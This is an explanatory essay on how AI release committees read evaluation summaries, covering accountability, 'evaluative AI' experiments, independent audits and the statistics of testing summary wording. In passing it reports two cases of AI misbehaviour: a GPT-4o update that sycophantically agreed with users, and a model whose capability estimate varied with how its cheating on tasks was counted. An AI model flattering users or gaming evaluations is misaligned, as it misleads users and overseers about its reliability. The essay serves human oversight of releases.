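Experiments with AI systems give little support for the idea that signing one's name to a written reason makes a person more careful. In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, some people were told that they alone were responsible for their choice and would have to justify it. This had a significant effect when the researchers included everyone, but not when they left out the 106 people who couldn't say afterwards whether they had received the instruction. The researchers judged the effect not to be robust and declined to interpret it. The study also couldn't have shown that accountability improves decisions, because none of the three systems was the right answer.

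*Check the box!* describes an experiment whose tasks had right answers. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI system, and the researchers made some of them responsible for the decision. In the first task, these participants picked 4.16 suitable applicants on average, compared with 4.10 in the control group. In the second, they picked 4.19, compared with 4.46. Neither difference was significant.

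The effect of accountability may depend on the audience. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know before they form a view that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A committee that reports to an executive who is eager to launch knows what its audience wants. Written reasons may work better if an outside auditor will read them.

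Recording dissent is worthwhile even if it doesn't make anyone more careful. If a model causes harm after release, the organisation can check whether a reviewer predicted it and why the others disagreed.

### Evidence for and against in place of a recommendation

A summary usually ends with a recommendation, which reviewers may accept without much thought. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI advisers instead give evidence for and against each option and let the person choose, an approach he called "evaluative AI". A release summary written this way would list the reasons to approve the model and the reasons to hold it, without recommending either. Three experiments have tested versions of this idea on members of the public.

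| | House prices | Illegal posts | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 450 | 375 |
| How often the AI was wrong | Half of the time, by design | Half of the time, by design | About a quarter of the time |
| How people saw the evidence | On screen for every option | Arguments they could inspect for several options | Only after pressing a button |
| Result compared with a recommendation | Better estimates, less reliance on wrong answers | More correct choices when the AI was wrong | No clear difference |

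The house-price study comes from *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). Participants divided 100 points among "low", "medium" and "high" to show how likely they thought each price was. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, and others saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

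People without a recommendation were more accurate than people with one, with an average Brier score of 0.267 compared with 0.290 (p = .016), and took about as long. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often (53% of the time compared with 74%), but also disagreed with its correct predictions more often (24% compared with 18%).

Whether leaving out the recommendation helps depends on how often the adviser is right. Doing so prevented up to 21 mistakes per 100 wrong predictions but lost about 7 correct answers per 100 right ones. If people followed a better AI at the same rates, leaving out its recommendation would do more harm than good once it was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A careful evaluation team is probably right more often than that.

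Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked people to report illegal social media posts under the correct provision of German law. When the AI was wrong, 74% of those who could read arguments for and against several provisions chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion and a reason for it. When the AI was right, 82% chose correctly with the arguments and 87% with the suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision when the AI was right took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 with the suggestion.

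Part of the gain may have come from removing the highlight rather than from the arguments, because the interface highlighted the suggested provision for one group and preselected nothing for the other. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that reading arguments on both sides did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, so a committee that adopts this format shouldn't expect it to improve written justifications.

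The third experiment, reported in Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no benefit. People estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. Participants worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI help.

| Help from the AI | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
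| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on display, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation ("Evaluative AI") | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = .154), so the poor average for Evaluative AI doesn't prove that it made people perform worse. But a rough 95% interval puts that average between 0.01 better and 0.07 worse than with no help, so any improvement is probably small. People using Evaluative AI were also significantly slower than those who worked alone.

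According to Kornowicz, they also engaged only superficially with the evidence. Of the 91 people in the group, 57 (63%) opened both sides for all four individuals, usually within a few seconds of each other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of 208 people opened both evidence documents for every claim they checked, and the researchers called the importance of evidence in their study "striking". Writers can describe almost the same rate as low or high engagement, depending on what they expected. Opening a document also doesn't mean using it, and participants in the second study still followed the AI's wrong advice about 36% of the time.

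Several differences could explain why Le's result was favourable and Kornowicz's wasn't. Le's participants saw the evidence without asking for it. In Kornowicz's study, the group with evidence on display scored better on average than the group that had to press buttons to see it, though the difference could be due to chance. Le's AI was wrong half of the time, which favours any format that makes people less inclined to follow it. Kornowicz's task had only two possible answers, so there were fewer alternatives for the evidence to bring to mind. And Le had no unaided group, so the format could have worked better than a recommendation but no better than having no help.

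A list of arguments on both sides can also mislead. When Le and colleagues asked a smaller group to explain their choices, everyone who saw evidence for all three possible prices misjudged the price of one particular house, because the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price. If the writer of an evaluation summary picks weak reasons to hold back the model and strong reasons to release it, the summary will steer reviewers even if it contains no recommendation. One solution is to have one person write the case for release and another the case against, and to show reviewers both without a recommendation. Reviewers can see the recommendation after they have recorded their own view.

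### Separating evaluators from deciders

People who have promised a launch date are poorly placed to judge whether a worrying test result is a fluke. An organisation can reduce this conflict of interest by having one team run the tests and report the results, while other people decide whether the risk is acceptable. The testers then have no launch date to meet, and the people making the decision can't quietly rerun a test until the model passes.

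But separation makes the deciders more dependent on the summary, because they no longer see the tests. To compensate, evaluators could attend the meeting, and any tester could attach a short statement that nobody else may edit. For the GPT-4o update, this would have shown the testers' own words to the people who made the decision, if they hadn't already seen them.

An internal team still works for the company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that outside auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company selected. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. To protect their independence, the auditors would disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between audit and industry jobs.

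The auditors should have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as technical data. They could then compare the testers' original notes with the summary the committee received, and see whether the summary presented a serious concern as a mild one.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can support. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. The phrase "independently audited" could therefore mean very little in a summary that doesn't give the level.

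An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within weeks if the developer changes the model or its filters. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

### The cost in time

Suppose six reviewers each spend an hour reading 30 transcripts, an hour on their private judgement and the summary, and two hours in the meeting. The review then takes 24 hours of staff time, which is little for a major release but a lot for every minor update. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so the expected size of a change is not a safe guide to its risk. In a lighter review, two people could read transcripts and record their judgements, and the full procedure would follow if either of them would hold the release.

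Rushing the full procedure could defeat its purpose. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on a face-recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium and 31% under low. These differences were not significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the study doesn't establish whether hurried people accept more mistakes. Still, giving a committee the summary only an hour before its meeting would be an avoidable risk.

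### When the rule didn't foresee the result

Rules written in advance can fail when something unexpected happens. OpenAI would have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o under the rule "release the update if it passes our tests and users prefer it". A rule can also turn out to be ambiguous. A committee that had agreed to hold any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would not have known what to do with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate was 11, 71 or over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating.

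These cases are a reason to treat the rule as a minimum. A model that fails any condition isn't released, but one that passes them all can still be held back if a reviewer raises a concern the rule doesn't cover. The reviewer could then have a few days to name a test that would confirm or remove the concern, so that a vague worry doesn't become a veto. For the GPT-4o update, testers who felt something was off could have asked for 100 conversations in which the user was plainly wrong and counted how often the model agreed.

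Waiving a failed condition should be harder than adding a new concern. Sometimes the test is broken, for example because the grader marked harmless replies as malware. But a team that wants to launch can nearly always find some fault in a test it has failed, so a waiver should require a written reason and the approval of someone outside that team.

This asymmetry will delay some models that were safe. The organisation can find out how many by logging each concern and whether it proved justified. After a few dozen releases, the committee could see how often testers' concerns were justified and use that to decide how much weight to give the next one.

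## Testing whether a summary steers its readers

An organisation can find out how easily its own reviewers are swayed by giving different reviewers equivalent summaries of the same evaluation and comparing their decisions. It can't learn this from studies of students and shoppers.

### Writing and checking two versions

Suppose a company writes two summaries of an old evaluation in which testers sent a model 100 requests for malicious software and the model complied with three. The company could write in one that the model "refused 97 of 100 requests and complied with the rest", and in the other that the model "complied with 3 of 100 requests and refused the rest". It would keep everything else the same, including the length, the order of the results and the description of the safety filters. If it also moved the limitations to the last page of one version, it couldn't tell which change had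 affected reviewers' decisions.

Twenty independent readers who won't take part in the experiment then check that the versions are equivalent. Ten read one version and ten read the other. They all answer the same factual questions, such as how many harmful replies the model gave, whether the filters were on, and which languages the testers left out. They can look at the page while they answer, and they have no time limit. If nearly everyone can answer a question from one version and several people can't answer it from the other, the company rewrites the summaries and tests them again with new readers.

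The same readers should say what they think the writer believes about the model, in case one wording hints at the writer's opinion. The company can weaken such a hint by filling in a standard template for each version and telling reviewers that it did so.

### Assigning reviewers and recording their answers

A computer randomly assigns each reviewer one version. It does this separately for each profession, so that one version doesn't happen to get most of the engineers. Reviewers work alone and submit their answers before they discuss anything.

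| What to record | Question | What a difference between the groups would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Would you release this model with its current filters?" | The wording steered the decision |
| Estimated failure rate | "Out of 1,000 similar requests, how many would the model comply with?" | One version is easier to misread |
| Confidence | "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that your decision is right?" | The wording changed how sure people felt |
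| Requests for more data | "What else would you need to see?" | One version made people look harder |

Reviewers make their decision before estimating a rate because estimating makes people do arithmetic, which could weaken the effect of the wording. The decision is also the primary outcome, and the company should record that before anyone takes part.

The reviewers' estimates help explain why their decisions differ. If those who read about the three failures also expect more failures in future, the company needs to present the number more clearly. If both groups expect about 30 failures in 1,000 but one approves less often, the wording probably changed how bad 3% seemed, and a written limit on the failure rate might help more.

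Using an old evaluation keeps the experiment from leading anyone to release a dangerous model. To test a summary that leaves something out, the company can add a third group that reads the full report.

### What makes a decision wrong

Suppose 60% of reviewers approve the model after reading a summary that reports refusals, and 50% approve it after reading one that reports compliance. The wording may have steered some of them, but the experiment can't show which group decided badly.

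To show that, researchers need a "decision problem", which Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, define using statistical decision theory. It has four parts:

- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown
- the actions a person can choose
- the payoff for each action in each state
- the information the person receives and how it relates to the true state

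Participants need enough information about all four parts that they could, in principle, work out the best choice. Researchers can then compare the participants' decisions with those of a perfectly rational reader who has the same information.

For the malware test, the company could tell reviewers that half of the models in the experiment comply with 2% of requests, which is acceptable, and half with 6%, which is too high. Each summary reports 100 randomly chosen requests, and reviewers score points as follows:

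| | True rate is 2% | True rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −40 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

A model with a true rate of 2% has an 18.2% chance of complying with exactly three of 100 requests, and a model with a true rate of 6% has an 8.6% chance. After seeing three failures, a rational reader therefore puts the chance of a 6% rate at 8.6 / (8.6 + 18.2), or about 32%. Releasing the model would score 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 40, or about −6 points on average, so the reader should hold it. With two failures, the chance of a 6% rate falls to 13%, and the reader should release it.

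Holding the model after three failures is the right decision even though its true rate is probably acceptable. Similarly, Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is for likely rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

The payoffs also show how much steering lowers a reviewer's score. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the best possible score with the information to the best possible score without it. In the malware example, a rational reader with no summary would hold every model and score 0. With the summaries, the reader would average about 2.3 points per model. If the refusal wording persuaded an otherwise perfect reviewer to also release models with three failures, the average would fall to about 1.4.

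Before recruiting anyone, designers can calculate the best scores reviewers could get with and without the summaries. If the summaries barely raise the best score, reviewers have little reason to read them carefully, and the designers should change the payoffs or the cases.

For this kind of analysis, Hullman and colleagues require more than one possible state across the experiment. The company therefore needs several cases with different true rates, not one evaluation shown to everyone. It could simulate the cases or draw small samples from evaluations large enough to give a reliable rate.

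### How often studies meet this standard

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, mostly from 2018 to 2021. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions (10 of 39, or 26%, in total). Four reported too little detail to tell. The other 25, including van Berkel and colleagues' comparison of text with scatterplots, did not give participants enough information.

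These counts come from the version published in 2025. Jessica Hullman (2024) gave the figure as 6 of 35 (17%) in *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, a blog post about an earlier draft.

In addition, only seven of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge their answers, and 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. Participants who lose nothing by approving a bad model may answer carelessly or guess what the researchers count as a good decision.

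A study that fails this strict standard can still show, through random assignment, that one display led to different decisions from another. But Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't call those decisions biased if participants never had the information to make better ones.

Some researchers deliberately leave out the payoffs, hoping that participants will apply their real priorities. Hullman and colleagues reply that people in an experiment don't have the goals they would have at work, so each participant fills in the missing payoffs differently. An organisation testing its own staff can partly solve this problem by using the limits in its release policy. If the policy has no limits, the experiment will at least reveal that.

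### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers depends on the smallest difference the company wants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For approval rates of 50% and 60%:

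n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The experiment therefore needs about 770 reviewers, 385 per group. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different formula, which gives 388 per group. If one reviewer in ten fails to finish, the company has to recruit about 428 per group to end up with 385.

| Approval rates | Gap | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,562 |
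| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 30 points | 36 |
| 50% and 90% | 40 points | 17 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many reviewers. With 20 people per group, the company can reliably detect only a gap of about 40 points or larger. If the true gap were 10 points, the company would have about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it.

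A small pilot can show whether reviewers understand the questions, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect's size. Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to choose the smallest difference that would matter and to treat published effects as upper limits, since journals favour striking results. For a release committee, even a small change in each member's chance of approving may matter, because majority voting can enlarge it. If five members vote independently, raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the chance of majority approval from 50% to 68%.

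Votes cast after a discussion give the experiment much less information, because committee members influence one another. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the size of each group and ICC measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 to 1. For committees of six with an ICC of 0.5, the multiplier is 3.5, and the company would need about 1,350 reviewers for each version. If every committee voted unanimously, each committee's six votes would count as one.

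Few organisations have 770 reviewers, but several companies could run the same experiment and pool their results, an option Hickey and colleagues suggest for medical researchers who can't find enough patients.

### What a small group of experts can do

The other option is to ask each expert for many decisions. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) notes that researchers in psychophysics, the study of perception, usually test a few people many times, while social psychologists test many people a few times each.

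A company with 20 experts could write 24 short cases, each a one-paragraph summary of a different model. Half of the experts see 12 of the cases with the refusal wording and the other 12 with the compliance wording. The other half see the same cases with the wordings swapped. Nobody reads the same case twice, and every case appears equally often in both wordings. The company mixes the wordings and varies the order of the cases so that neither wording appears mostly at the end, when people are tired. At two or three minutes per case, the session takes about an hour.

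This produces 480 decisions, but they provide less information than one decision from each of 480 people would. A lenient expert may approve nearly everything, and experts will probably approve an AI model with no failures however the summary describes it. The analysis therefore has to account for differences between people and between cases, usually with a mixed-effects model, which estimates both kinds of variation along with the effect of the wording.

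A rough calculation suggests that 20 experts could detect an average effect of about 15 points, while 40 experts making one decision each could detect only effects of about 40 points or more. This assumes that approval rates are near 50% and that the effect of wording varies by about 10 points (one standard deviation) from person to person and from case to case.

The number of cases also limits precision. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that the usual power calculations fail when researchers sample both people and cases, because those calculations ignore variation between cases. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, an average over four cases has a standard error of at least 10 / √4, or 5 points, however many reviewers take part. With 25 cases, that minimum falls to 2 points. Another company that repeats the experiment should therefore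 write new cases as well as recruit new people.

Wording may sway experts more in short cases than in a 20-page summary, so the experiment could overstate the effect in a real review. The company could follow it with a few full-length summaries to see whether the effect is in the same direction.

### Showing that an effect is small

If the experiment finds no significant difference, the company can use an equivalence test to show that the effect of wording is probably smaller than a limit set in advance. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can prove an effect is exactly zero.

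The method reverses the usual starting assumption of no effect. Researchers assume that the effect is at least as large as the limit, first in one direction and then in the other, and check whether the data rule out both assumptions. With a 5% error rate for each check, this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits.

Here are three invented results, judged against limits of 10 and 5 percentage points:

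| Approved after refusal wording | Approved after compliance wording | Difference (90% interval) | Within 10 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 of 385 | 204 of 385 | 2.1 points (−3.8 to 8.0) | Yes | Not shown |
| 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 points (−26 to 26) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5,300 of 10,000 | 5,100 of 10,000 | 2.0 points (0.8 to 3.2) | Yes | Yes |

With 385 reviewers per group, the company can say that the wording probably changed approval by less than 10 points, but it can't say the change was less than 5. With 20 per group, the effect could be very large even if both groups' results are identical. The third result is statistically significant even though it falls within both limits, because a very large sample can detect an effect too small to matter.

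Equivalence tests need large samples. Even if the wording had no effect, the company would need about 430 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect was within 10 points, and about 1,700 for 5 points.

The choice of limit can decide the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of earlier experiments, applied equivalence tests to two non-significant results with a limit of 0.20 standard deviations. One passed (p = .003) and the other narrowly failed (p = .051). Both would have passed with a limit of 0.25, and neither would have with 0.10. A company could therefore get the conclusion it wanted by choosing its limit after seeing the data.

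The limit should depend on how large a change would matter to the decision. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research, where one common limit is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because patients start to say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. A release committee could set its limit by deciding how much change in its approval rate it would accept from wording alone. For the five-member committee above, a limit of 10 percentage points per member would allow the committee's approval rate to change by 18 points, and a limit of 5 would allow a change of about 9.

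### Results that mislead

A well-run experiment can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the versions contain different facts, as in the health-news trials, where some versions had added warnings. Hullman and colleagues found similar problems in studies of AI advice, where some groups saw more useful information than others or learned after each decision whether they had been right. The check by independent readers should catch most such differences in the summaries, but someone also has to compare the instructions and feedback each group received.

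Participants may also guess the purpose of the experiment, especially experts who read 24 cases and notice that some give the number of refusals and others the number of failures. They may then correct for the wording or give the answer they think the researchers want. To make the purpose harder to guess, the company can say, truthfully, that it is studying how reviewers use summaries, and include some cases that differ in other ways. At the end, it can ask participants what they thought the experiment was about, to check whether this description hid the purpose as well as a similar cover story did in the peer-review trial. The main analysis should still include those who guessed correctly, because one version may make the purpose easier to guess, in which case removing them would make the groups no longer comparable.

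Trust ratings are easy to collect and often show an effect, but they may not show whether a summary changed people's decisions. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the accuracy wording raised trust without clearly changing which system people chose. A company that measured only trust might have reported that its summaries steered decisions. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people can report the same trust and still decide differently. Wu and colleagues warn that ratings of satisfaction or confidence may have no clear relationship, or even an inverse one, to how well people use information.

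Lay participants are cheaper than experts, and a company can recruit 770 of them in a few days. They are useful for finding confusing sentences, but they can't substitute for the committee. AI experts could be less sensitive to wording, as clinicians seemed to be to spin, or more sensitive if they read quickly and trust the format.

Even the company's own reviewers may behave differently when no release depends on their answer. One way to check is to include a few past evaluations they haven't seen and compare their votes with what the committee decided at the time. If the committee held back most of those models and the reviewers vote to release nearly all of them, the reviewers are probably not treating the exercise like a real review.
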